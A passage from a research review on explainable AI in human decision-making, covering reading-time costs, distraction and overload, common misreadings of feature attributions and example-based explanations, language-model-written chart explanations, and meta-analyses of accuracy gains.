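Shorter explanations can reduce the delay, though people may want more detail. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) showed 44 people recommendations with explanations on a simulated smartwatch. Some explanations were ordinary sentences, while others listed only the user's activity, location and likely goal, and the object in use. People acted sooner with the short lists and found them easier to read, but were less satisfied with them.

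### Why average times mislead

An average delay of 6 seconds may not match any user's actual delay if, for example, half of the users skip the explanation and the other half spend 12 seconds on it. The times in the drop-out study were similarly uneven. In such cases, any benefit from reading also comes from only some of the users, so averages across all users understate both the time readers spend and the benefit they get.

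A single very long time can also shift an average. In the code-review study, one person spent 1,157 seconds on a change with full explanations. Removing that review from the 102 in its condition would lower the mean by about 10 seconds, more than half of the gap between full explanations and comments alone. The person may have been studying the explanation closely or doing something else. Lage and colleagues excluded people who took over five minutes on a question, assuming they had been distracted, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded nobody.

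The median better describes an ordinary case, but the mean is better for planning a working day because it reflects the time that long cases take. Two hundred final choices would take 44 minutes at the drop-out study's mean of 13.2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes at its median.

The code-review study was also too small to show that times were equal. The means and test statistic reported by Gao and colleagues imply a rough 95% interval of 36 seconds faster to 40 seconds slower for full explanations compared with the recommendation alone. To show that the times were practically equal, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. Narrowing the interval to 10 seconds either way would take roughly 500 participants instead of 34. The team also found an error in how its software assigned code changes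 to conditions, so some of the differences may come from the code changes themselves.

The comparison of eight groups has the same weakness. Silva and colleagues take their result to suggest that explanations reduce efficiency only minimally. But with about 36 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least two-thirds of a standard deviation.

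Nearly all of these figures also come from single sessions, in which participants guessed about 10 ages, judged 15 students or reviewed 9 code changes. People who use a system every day might learn to read its charts faster, or they might stop reading them, which would save time but lose the benefit.

### Working to a deadline

Time pressure changes how people use AI advice, though studies of it rarely isolate the effect of the explanation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) adapted the alien-medicine task. Participants got no help, a recommendation with an explanation before making their own first decision, the same help after that decision, or a random mix of these three. The explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine. No condition gave the recommendation alone, so the results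 apply to the recommendation and explanation together.

An experiment with 316 people compared work with and without time pressure, using on-screen timers to create the pressure. Under pressure, people who got help before deciding were faster than those in the other conditions, but they followed more of the AI's wrong answers. Neither difference appeared without pressure. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers switched on or off every five minutes. People who had worked under pressure kept behaving in much the same way after the timers disappeared, which suggests that habits formed in a busy period could last into a quiet one.

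More recent work in medicine also suggests that time pressure makes wrong advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study that tested AI recommendations without explanations, found that AI help reduced the overall drop in performance under time pressure, but that the pressure seemed to worsen automation bias, a form of overreliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, notes that strategies that force people to slow down may have drawbacks when time is short.

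A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the time pressure people face at work. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases. When there are many cases, a few seconds on each can matter a great deal.

### What a few seconds cost over a day

Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer decides 200 cases a day and an explanation adds an average of 6 seconds to each. That is 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes a day. If accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, the officer makes two more correct decisions a day, and each costs 10 minutes. In general,

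time per additional correct decision = extra time per case ÷ gain in accuracy,

which here is 6 ÷ 0.01 = 600 seconds. The number of cases makes no difference to this figure. If accuracy rose by 5 points instead of 1, each additional correct decision would cost 2 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the officer can work 20 minutes longer. In a fixed eight-hour day, the officer has 144 seconds for each of 200 cases. At 150 seconds each, the officer finishes 192 cases and leaves 8 undecided.

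| | Cases decided | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, 80% accurate | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| With explanation, 81% accurate | 192 | 155.5 | 36.5 |

The officer now makes fewer mistakes but also fewer correct decisions. Accuracy would have to reach 83.3% for the number of correct decisions to stay at 160. The explanation could still be worth the time at 81% if a wrong decision does much more harm than a delayed one. A bank that can decide the remaining eight applications the next morning may accept the delay, but an emergency department often can't.

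## How explanations distract and overload people

Explanations take time to read, and they can also distract people from their task, give them too much to process, or make them lose confidence in the system after seeing errors. For example, a loan officer may study a bar chart of influential factors when she should be reading the application. She may be unable to take in twelve bars at once, or she may notice one that makes no sense and stop believing the system. Researchers often treat these problems as one, but a shorter chart would reduce the overload and might still include the bar that makes no sense.

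### A meter that colours words as people type

Much of the evidence on distraction comes from the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a person's writing is. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) compared two versions of it. The prediction-only version showed just a gauge, which filled and turned green as the text became more positive, and emptied and turned red as it became more negative. The other version added a feature attribution by colouring words as soon as people typed them, green for positive and orange or red for negative.

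Both versions used the same simple model, which added up scores for 600 words. Springer and Whittaker trained it on 6,249 short entries about daily life by 164 people who had rated their own moods. Its mood ratings were off by an average of 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the model only added up word scores, the colours showed people almost everything about how it worked.

The analysis covers 74 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded another 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. Participants first watched animations of both versions with Latin filler text. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24 on the rating scale, p = 0.022). They then used each version in turn, writing at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience each time. Half started with each version. Afterwards, 37 people said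 they would prefer the coloured words in future and 37 preferred the gauge alone. Ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

Springer and Whittaker conclude that people gave up their favourable expectation after using the system. That is reasonable, but the numbers support it only loosely. The expected advantage was small, the final choice was about preference rather than accuracy, and the paper reports no test of whether the gap between the versions shrank. With 74 people, an even split is also compatible with about 39% to 61% preferring the coloured words. Still, only about half of the people preferred the version that they had expected to be better.

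Springer and Whittaker base their two proposed causes, distraction and the exposure of small errors, mainly on what participants wrote and said. Of the 37 who preferred the gauge alone, 13 gave distraction as a reason. One called the colours "obtrusive", and another would have minded them less if there had been a switch to turn them off. But participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each version, and their scores did not differ between versions (p = 0.95).

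The questionnaire result rules out a large average burden, but it could easily have missed a burden on a minority. With 74 people who each use both versions, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If the colours bothered only the 13 people who complained, those people's scores would have had to rise by nearly two standard deviations to move the average that far. Writing about an emotional experience is also demanding, and a score for the whole session may not reflect a few glances at a coloured word. Springer and Whittaker suggest that more sensitive measures, taken while people work, might give a different result. However, the comments may overstate the burden, because people wrote them to justify a choice they had just made and "distracting" is an easy reason to give.

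### Errors that the gauge had hidden

The coloured words also showed people mistakes that they could not have seen on the gauge. One participant felt that the word "isolated" carried their most negative thought, but the system had marked it as unimportant, and the participant "couldn't get past that". People who saw only the gauge sometimes thought the system was more sophisticated than it was. Among the people who preferred the gauge, 24% said that it took the whole context of their writing into account, although both versions added up the same word scores.

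Springer and Whittaker examined these reactions in interviews with 12 students who thought aloud as they used the E-meter. Six saw the coloured words while writing, and the other six saw them only after finishing and clicking a button. The analysis covers only the ten interviews that had sound recordings. Several students assumed that the gauge reflected the proportion of positive to negative words. The colours contradicted this, because one strongly negative word such as "angry" could outweigh several mildly positive ones, so a mostly green text could get a negative rating. Four of the 12 noticed a mismatch of this kind. One eventually worked out that "upset" counted for more than other words. Another, who had formed a theory from the gauge alone, said it was "falling apart" once the colours appeared.

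Users mistook some correct scores for errors, which could lower their confidence in the system. For example, the model scored the word "I" as slightly negative, which puzzled students who thought it should be neutral. Springer and Whittaker cite research linking frequent use of first-person singular words to depression and low mood.

An experiment with 41 people puts numbers on the loss of confidence. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, which also reports the 12 interviews, gave each person only one version of the E-meter. Participants rated how positive their own writing was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be. The gap between the two ratings, v, measures how far the system departed from what the person expected. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates of how accurate people thought the system was:

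gauge only: 6.99 − 1.74v

gauge and coloured words: 5.59 − 0.68v.

When the E-meter's rating matched a person's own view exactly, the colours lowered perceived accuracy from 7.0 to 5.6. When the two were three points apart, the colours raised it from 1.8 to 3.5. The effect changed from negative to positive at a gap of about 1.3 points. People whose expectations the system had met began to doubt it only when they saw it misjudge individual words. People who already thought the rating was off could see from the colours that the system was responding to their words, whereas some who had only the gauge guessed that it was measuring their typing speed.

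This pattern could also explain the even split among the 74 people in the other experiment, since gains in confidence for some would cancel losses for others. But the estimates are rough, because only 18 people saw the coloured words and the standard errors for two terms do not match their p-values. Participants also gave both ratings after seeing the display, so the colours may have changed the gap as well as the judgement of accuracy.

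People's loss of confidence in this system partly reflected a better understanding of it, though Springer and Whittaker treat the loss as a drawback of showing more. The model accounted for only a quarter of the variation in people's moods, and it classed "I was not thrilled" as positive because of the word "thrilled". A person who rated it close to perfect after one good result was overconfident, and the colours corrected that. Whether a loss of confidence is harmful depends on how good the system is and whether the visible flaw affects the answer.

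A field study in Springer's *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019) found similar reactions outside the laboratory. Advisers used a system that predicts which students are at risk, and most of its predictions agreed with their own assessments. Explanations could still polarise their views of the system, and in one case undermined a prediction.

### A visible model and missed mistakes

Users of the E-meter noticed errors because the explanation drew attention to them, but people can also miss errors because they are looking at the explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect from a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

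The design isolates the presentation of the model unusually well because everyone saw the same predicted price and the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and whether participants saw the weight it gave to each fact. The first experiment put about 250 people in each of the four resulting groups and another 252 in a group with no model.

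Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

Suppose a model values apartments by adding $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It then values a 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.6 million, including $600,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Hardly any buyer would pay that much for them. Someone who can see the weights has all the information they need to spot the problem. If they saw only the price, they would have to notice the odd layout and guess how the model handled it.

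People who saw the model's weights corrected the two mistaken prices less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted which group would correct more, because understanding the model might help people see where it fails or make them more willing to follow it. Those who saw the simpler model's two weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had not simply failed to understand it. People who saw the weights also did not follow the model more closely on the ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were.

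The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused people, and found much the same. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model and again afterwards. This allowed the researchers to measure how far people moved towards the model's figure, a quantity called the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate).

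Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. A person who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The average was about the same for the simplest model with visible weights as for the eight-fact model whose weights were hidden. But people who saw the weights corrected the model's large mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that making an estimate first had led people to look at the apartment before the weights took up their attention.

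They tested that suspicion in the fourth experiment, which repeated the first but showed some participants a line of text marking the unusual apartments as outliers. Without the text, people who could see the weights again corrected fewer mistakes. The difference between the groups practically disappeared when the text was shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as a sign of information overload, in which people with a lot of numbers to read overlooked the strange layout but did better when told about it.

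The experiment is good evidence that people who saw the weights had been failing to notice the odd apartments, but weaker evidence that the amount of information was the cause. There were only two weights to read. They could have distracted people from the extra bathrooms by attracting attention and prompting arithmetic, and the warning text would help in that case too. The text may also have been such a clear instruction to doubt the price that it removed any difference between the groups. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before every estimate, which made the weights hard to ignore. A buyer using such a model at home would have no reason to make that guess.

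An analysis of the first two experiments that the researchers had not planned in advance better fits the idea that the amount of information overloads people. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors in guessing the model's prediction and estimating the price, and their estimates differed most from the model's predictions. Because the analysis doesn't cover the two unusual apartments, it supports the idea that long, detailed displays hinder people in general more than it explains why people missed the model's mistakes.

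### When more detail helped

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, found reasons to doubt that designers should keep explanations as short as possible. They distinguished between simplifying an explanation by making it less sound and by making it less complete. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. For the loan model, a chart of 3 of the 12 factors with their true scores would be sound but incomplete. A statement that the model refuses everyone who earns under 32,000 would be unsound, because the model weighs income against other factors.

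The study used a music recommender that first found the 15 listeners most similar to the participant and picked artists they liked. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. The most sound explanations of a song showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version showed a single tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. The most complete explanations also included a flow chart of the whole process, the system's certainty and all 15 similar listeners.

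Each person's score for understanding was the number of correct statements about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores for understanding; most trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | 4 | Among the lowest scores; high perceived costs and low perceived benefits |
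| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average score; best balance of benefits and costs; least trust |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the most detailed set of explanations to overwhelm people and the medium set to work best. Instead, the two groups with complete explanations understood the system better and found the explanations more worth the effort. The flow chart seems to have been particularly helpful. People rarely consulted it, but half of those who did correctly described how the system chose artists.

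The group with the one-feature trees reported more mental demand and included the three people who trusted their explanations least. One person could not understand why the sheet repeatedly mentioned loudness but never energy. An explanation that is simple because it omits the real reasons can be harder to use than a longer one, since the reader has to work out why it doesn't fit. This finding is more about unsound explanations than short ones, because the same group also had the flow chart and the full list of similar listeners. The group also had the best balance of benefits and costs, where costs were the sum of mental demand, effort and frustration, so the explanations still seemed worthwhile overall despite the greater mental demand.

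Participants in the study also showed signs of overload. People who saw the real decision trees asked for more information or voiced uncertainty about twice as often as the others (an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3). They kept going back to the song sheets, and looked at the flow chart about half as often as people with the one-feature trees. The detailed sheets seem to have drawn their attention away from the flow chart, which would have helped them most.

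Each group had only four or five people, so one unusual person could change how the groups ranked, and Kulesza and colleagues present the work as a qualitative study. Every group received explanations, and none received explanations that were both unsound and incomplete. A researcher also asked participants after every song why the system had recommended it, which made studying the explanations their main task. People using the E-meter were trying to write, and the colours distracted them. The two sets of results are compatible if detail helps people who are trying to learn how a system works but hinders people who are trying to do something else.

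In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, and also interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff reported skipping long text, and the experts described overload from many plots. Twelve interviews can show that people recognise the problem, but not how common it is. People may also skip text for reasons other than overload. A nurse with patients waiting may sensibly decide that a long paragraph isn't worth reading. The researchers also chose staff with a range of language backgrounds, and some of them may find any long German text hard to read. The experts were mostly describing other people's difficulties.

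### Telling the three problems apart

Adding coloured words to the E-meter gave people something new to look at while they wrote, gave them more to take in, and let them see the system's errors. Comparing the two versions can't show which of these changes mattered, but an experiment that varied one at a time could.

| Problem | What the researcher varies | What should happen if this is the problem |
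|---|---|---|
| Distraction | The same coloured words appear during writing or after it | People write more slowly, pause more or look away from their text more often, but only when the colours appear during writing |
| Too much to process | 5 or 50 coloured words, all shown after writing | With 50, people remember less of what matters and miss more oddities; extra time reduces the difference |
| Loss of confidence | The same number of coloured words, with or without one that looks wrong | Ratings and reliance fall after the wrong-looking word, while writing and memory stay the same |

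The most useful way to measure distraction is to record what people do during the task. Researchers could log keystrokes to see whether people stop typing when a word turns red, and use eye tracking to see whether they looked at it. In the 41-person experiment, 17 people said they had changed their writing to influence the E-meter's response. That is more direct evidence of interference than a complaint about colours, although the 17 include people who saw only the gauge.

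The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire cannot separate the three problems, because frustration at an interruption, at a crowded screen or at a system that treats "isolated" as unimportant could each raise the score. A better test of overload in the apartment-price task would vary the number of weights shown and then ask people how many bedrooms the last apartment had. If they forget equally often with two weights and with eight, the amount of information probably did not make them overlook the layout.

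To tell whether a loss of confidence is useful, a study needs to include cases where the system is right as well as cases where it is wrong. If people who see an odd-looking word in an explanation reject more of the system's wrong answers and few of its right ones, the explanation has helped them. If they reject both equally, it has only made them warier. Trust ratings would fall in either case, so they can't distinguish between the two.

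Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, where the system starts with a simple explanation and gives more detail on request. This would remove the colours from the screen while people write, give them less to read, and hide small errors until they ask for more detail. If users then had a better experience, it would be unclear which change had helped. This matters because if the benefit came only from hiding errors, people would be more comfortable with the system but no better at noticing when it was wrong.

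## How people misread explanations

People can read an explanation carefully and still draw a wrong conclusion, even when every number in it is correct, because they fill in what it leaves out.

### Three wrong conclusions from one attribution

Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple model gives every loan applicant a refusal score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with no problems scores 0.1. An applicant with an income under 32,000, a missed payment in the last year, or both, scores 0.7. Anna has both problems, and the feature attribution for her refusal is

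0.1 (starting score) + 0.3 (low income) + 0.3 (missed payment) = 0.7.

The shares are equal because SHAP averages over every order of adding the details. Whichever problem comes first raises the score by 0.6 and the other then adds nothing, so each averages 0.3. (SHAP normally starts from the model's average output, but starting from an applicant with no problems keeps the arithmetic simple.)

A loan officer might subtract 0.3 for the missed payment from Anna's score of 0.7, get 0.4, and tell her that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment. But she would still score 0.7, because a low income is enough for a refusal. Raising her income alone would not help either, but fixing both problems would bring her score down to 0.1. An attribution divides up the output that the model gave, so someone has to run the model again to find out what it would give for different inputs.

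The officer might also remember that a missed payment "adds 0.3" and apply this to the next applicant, although the same fact can add a different amount in each case. Ben, for example, has a good income and one missed payment. He also scores 0.7, but his missed payment accounts for 0.6 of it because he has no second problem that accounts for part of the increase.

Finally, the officer might wrongly conclude from Anna's 0.3 that a missed payment makes a borrower 30 percentage points more likely to default. If the bank's records showed that 8% of borrowers with a missed payment default, compared with 5% of the others, the attribution would still accurately describe the model, but the model would be giving missed payments far too much weight. The 0.3 would also stay the same if the missed payment were the bank's mistake. An officer who knew about the mistake could see from the attribution that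 the model had counted it against Anna.

### Easy explanations and the gaps in them

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The explanations described models that predict whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. About half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up seven weighted measurements, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree, which uses only three of the seven. Both models are simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could make sure every explanation matched its model exactly.

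Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. For each explanation, they marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two. The table lists the statements that could not be judged from the logistic regression explanations; two of them were different for the decision tree.

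| Explanation | Open statement | Correct on settled statements | Correct on open statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of each measurement's overall importance | Higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of how one person's result changes with two measurements | BMI and glucose are the most influential factors for this person | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | BMI and glucose are the most influential factors for this person | 53% | 39% |
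| The whole model, as an equation or a tree | Higher blood pressure and BMI would lower the predicted risk | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. For every explanation except the counterfactual, people recognised an open statement less often than the one time in three expected from random guessing. About four in five gave a definite answer about BMI and insulin that the bar chart could not support, because the chart ranked the measurements by importance but did not show whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk.

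Participants rated the bar chart and the map as the easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that easy explanations are also the most misleading. They suggest readers assume that any factor an explanation mentions is the most important one. An easy explanation may also give readers little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The results only partly support this conclusion. On the open statements, only the counterfactual explanation differed significantly from the other types. People found the whole model the hardest to understand, but they were not significantly better at seeing its limits than the bar chart's.

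Participants who cannot follow an explanation can also get an open statement right in this test by answering "cannot infer". Participants gave that answer for 1.9 of the eight statements on average, although it was correct for four. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that they gave it for about 28% of open statements and 19% of settled ones, so it was a weak sign that someone had noticed a gap.

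Some of the wrong answers may have come from general knowledge. Many people have heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes, and they could have agreed with the first open statement for that reason. That would be the same mistake the loan officer makes when reading facts about borrowers into a description of a model. Each type of explanation also had only one open statement per model, so the wording of the statements may explain some of the differences between types.

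Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On settled statements, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, for all four types of explanation. On open statements, those who wrongly gave a definite answer tended to be more confident than those who did not. This difference was significant for the bar chart and the whole model, one of the easiest explanations and the hardest, but not for the map or the counterfactual.

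People who did well on settled statements did not do significantly better on open ones. Testing only whether people can repeat or apply what an explanation contains would miss the problem. Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of limitations would solve it, because an explanation leaves out too much to list. They propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance, but have not tested this.

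### What doctors took the example patients to mean

People can mistake the few examples in an example-based explanation for all of the evidence. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) showed ten oncologists from one hospital a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return. The oncologists thought aloud as they looked at a patient's risk score of 61%, first on its own and then with an explanation, and they also looked at a second, more complex case. The explanation compared the patient's details with those of a few "influential examples", similar past patients from the model's training data.

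Seven of the ten oncologists said the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood the idea behind it. The oncologists tended to think the score compared the patient with only the two to four people on the screen, although it was based on more than 1,000 patients, as shown on the display. One asked whether the comparison was with "the 2 other patients here or a bigger group". Some thought the table only repeated the hospital's records and did not realise that the tool had analysed them.

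This misreading made the predictions look weaker than they were. One oncologist rejected the score in the complex case because the example patient had received different surgery and treatment. The model had learned from over 1,000 patients, so this objection was much weaker than it would have been if the score depended on that one patient. Some doubt was still justified, because the model was right for 68% of 200 test patients and the display did not show its accuracy.

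Two oncologists recalled that the score had been clear on its own, but this does not show that the score alone would have served them better. They raised this unprompted, whereas the figure of seven probably includes answers to direct questions, such as whether the system was "misleading or clear". Another oncologist said that knowing only the 61% was "not enough", and one found everything clearer once the examples appeared. All ten worked in the same department. Most spoke in English although they mainly use Spanish at work, which may have made them sound more confused than they were.

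Several oncologists wanted to know which details mattered most and how the risk would change with a different treatment. Anjara and colleagues suggest adding what-if analysis to such tools. This would show how the model's output changes when someone enters another treatment, but a doctor could easily mistake that change for the effect of the treatment itself. If doctors had given chemotherapy mainly to patients with a worse outlook, the model might predict a higher risk with chemotherapy even if the treatment helped.

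### Whether training or thinking style makes a difference

Knowing how AI works does not always prevent people from reading too much into an explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no background in AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made exactly the same moves, and differed only in what appeared on the screen as their "thinking":

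- One gave a reason, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One stated its action, such as "I will stand still".
- One displayed five numbers, with no labels.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was. Participants did not know this and could not tell which number belonged to which action. Even with labels, the numbers would not have explained why one action was better than another.

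Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. The AI students ranked the robot with the numbers as less understandable than the one that stated its actions, but more intelligent. The people without an AI background showed no clear preference on intelligence. They had less confidence in the robot with the numbers than in the one that stated its actions, while the students showed no difference in confidence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the AI students were more prone to it. The students had learned about this kind of algorithm, so they may have seen the numbers as a sign of sound calculation even though they could not interpret them.

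The AI students also ranked the robot that gave reasons first on all five qualities. But a separate language system had produced those reasons to sound like what a person might think when making the same moves, and they did not describe how the robot had chosen its actions. Friendliness was the only quality on which people without an AI background clearly preferred this robot to the one that stated its actions.

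These rankings measure impressions, not understanding. The two groups were similar in age and education, but one came from a university course and the other from an online job site, so AI training may not account for the whole difference. In the disease-risk study by Xuan and colleagues, which did test understanding, people with more education did somewhat better on both settled and open statements. A background in science or technology had no significant effect on the open statements.

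How much people enjoy thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition, may matter less than one would expect. Cau and Spano's loan study found no significant differences in accuracy or mental effort between people with low and high need for cognition. Both groups gave the most weight to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and the least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Small differences may still exist, particularly for individual types of explanation, because only about a sixth of participants saw each type. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait might matter more in simpler tasks.

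The loan study also shows that how clear an explanation seems to users is a poor guide to how useful it is. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, yet counterfactuals improved their overall accuracy, while feature attributions did not.

### Asking a language model to explain the chart

One response to these problems is to have a language model describe the explanation in plain words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people recruited online. Participants saw seven visualizations, including feature attributions and a saliency map, both with and without a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text said what the AI was for, how to read the chart and what it showed in this case. After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting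 its prediction.

| Rating | Chart only | Chart and text | Estimated gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) |

Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and most for the two that people had found hardest. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than frequent users. Participants spent about 5% longer on pages with the text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention and honesty checks, but their gains were similar (0.38 and 0.28). An earlier study with 63 people and an older language model also found gains of about this size.

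Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly. In the disease-risk study, people who misread the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits, so a rise in self-rated understanding could mean better understanding or more confident misreading. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. They also found that nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding, but this would happen whether participants understood the charts or misread them.

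Parts of the text could have raised trust without explaining anything. The researchers instructed the language model to present the chart as support for human decisions and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, the text included an earlier study's finding that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Participants who saw only the heatmap did not get this information. The researchers also did not compare the text with a short caption written by a person, which might have worked just as well.

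The text for the circuit board included a warning that the heatmap showed where the model had found something unusual, not why it was there or what kind of defect it was. Such a warning could prevent a misreading. A language model could add similar warnings to an attribution, for example that Anna's 0.3 does not mean she would have got the loan without the missed payment. But it could also misread the chart and repeat the mistake in fluent prose.

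Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving people settled and open statements about the same charts, with and without the text. If the text improves understanding, people who see it should answer "cannot infer" more often for open statements and less often for settled ones.

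## Whether explanations improve decisions enough to repay their cost

An explanation that takes time to read and is easy to misread can still be worth showing if people make better decisions with it. A single experiment is rarely enough to tell whether they do, because the effect is probably small. The best estimates come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments.

### The average gain

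Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose the right answer in a classification task. Each effect below is standardized: it is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual people's scores.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
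|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against prediction only (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The explanation's own contribution is the 0.09, since the 0.52 includes the benefit of the AI's answer.

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or nine more correct decisions in a thousand. If an explanation adds 6 seconds to each decision, as in the earlier loan example, each additional correct decision requires 6 ÷ 0.009 = 667 seconds of extra time, or about 11 minutes. At the ends of the interval, the extra time would be about 6 minutes or 100 minutes.

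Eleven minutes of a loan officer's time costs a bank much less than a bad loan of 12,000, so even a gain this small could justify the time. Sorting one more product review correctly would not. For important decisions, then, doubt about whether the gain is real is a bigger problem than its small size.

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common flaws were not saying how participants were assigned to groups and excluding some of them after assignment. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the 0.28 is a rough figure. The estimate from the low-risk studies is not significantly different from zero, and with an effect of 0.05, each additional correct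 decision in the loan example would take 20 minutes.

Earlier meta-analyses found much the same. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14 articles and found an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The 2026 estimate is also 0.09, but is more precise because it includes more studies.

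The small size of this effect also explains why individual studies often find no effect. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 between two groups. With 100 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger.

### No clear winner among types of explanation

Haag also estimated the effect of each type of explanation, compared with the prediction alone.

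| Type | 2024 version, 14 articles | 2026 version, 27 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

In the 2026 version, only feature attributions have an interval that excludes zero. The differences between explanation types are not significant (p = 0.49), so this result does not show that attributions work best. The order of the types also changed completely between the two versions, with attributions moving from last place to first, so a bank could not use these figures to choose between a bar chart and a counterfactual.

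Explanations may matter much more in a few settings than the average suggests. About half of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. When Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10. Most studies are therefore compatible with a similar small effect.

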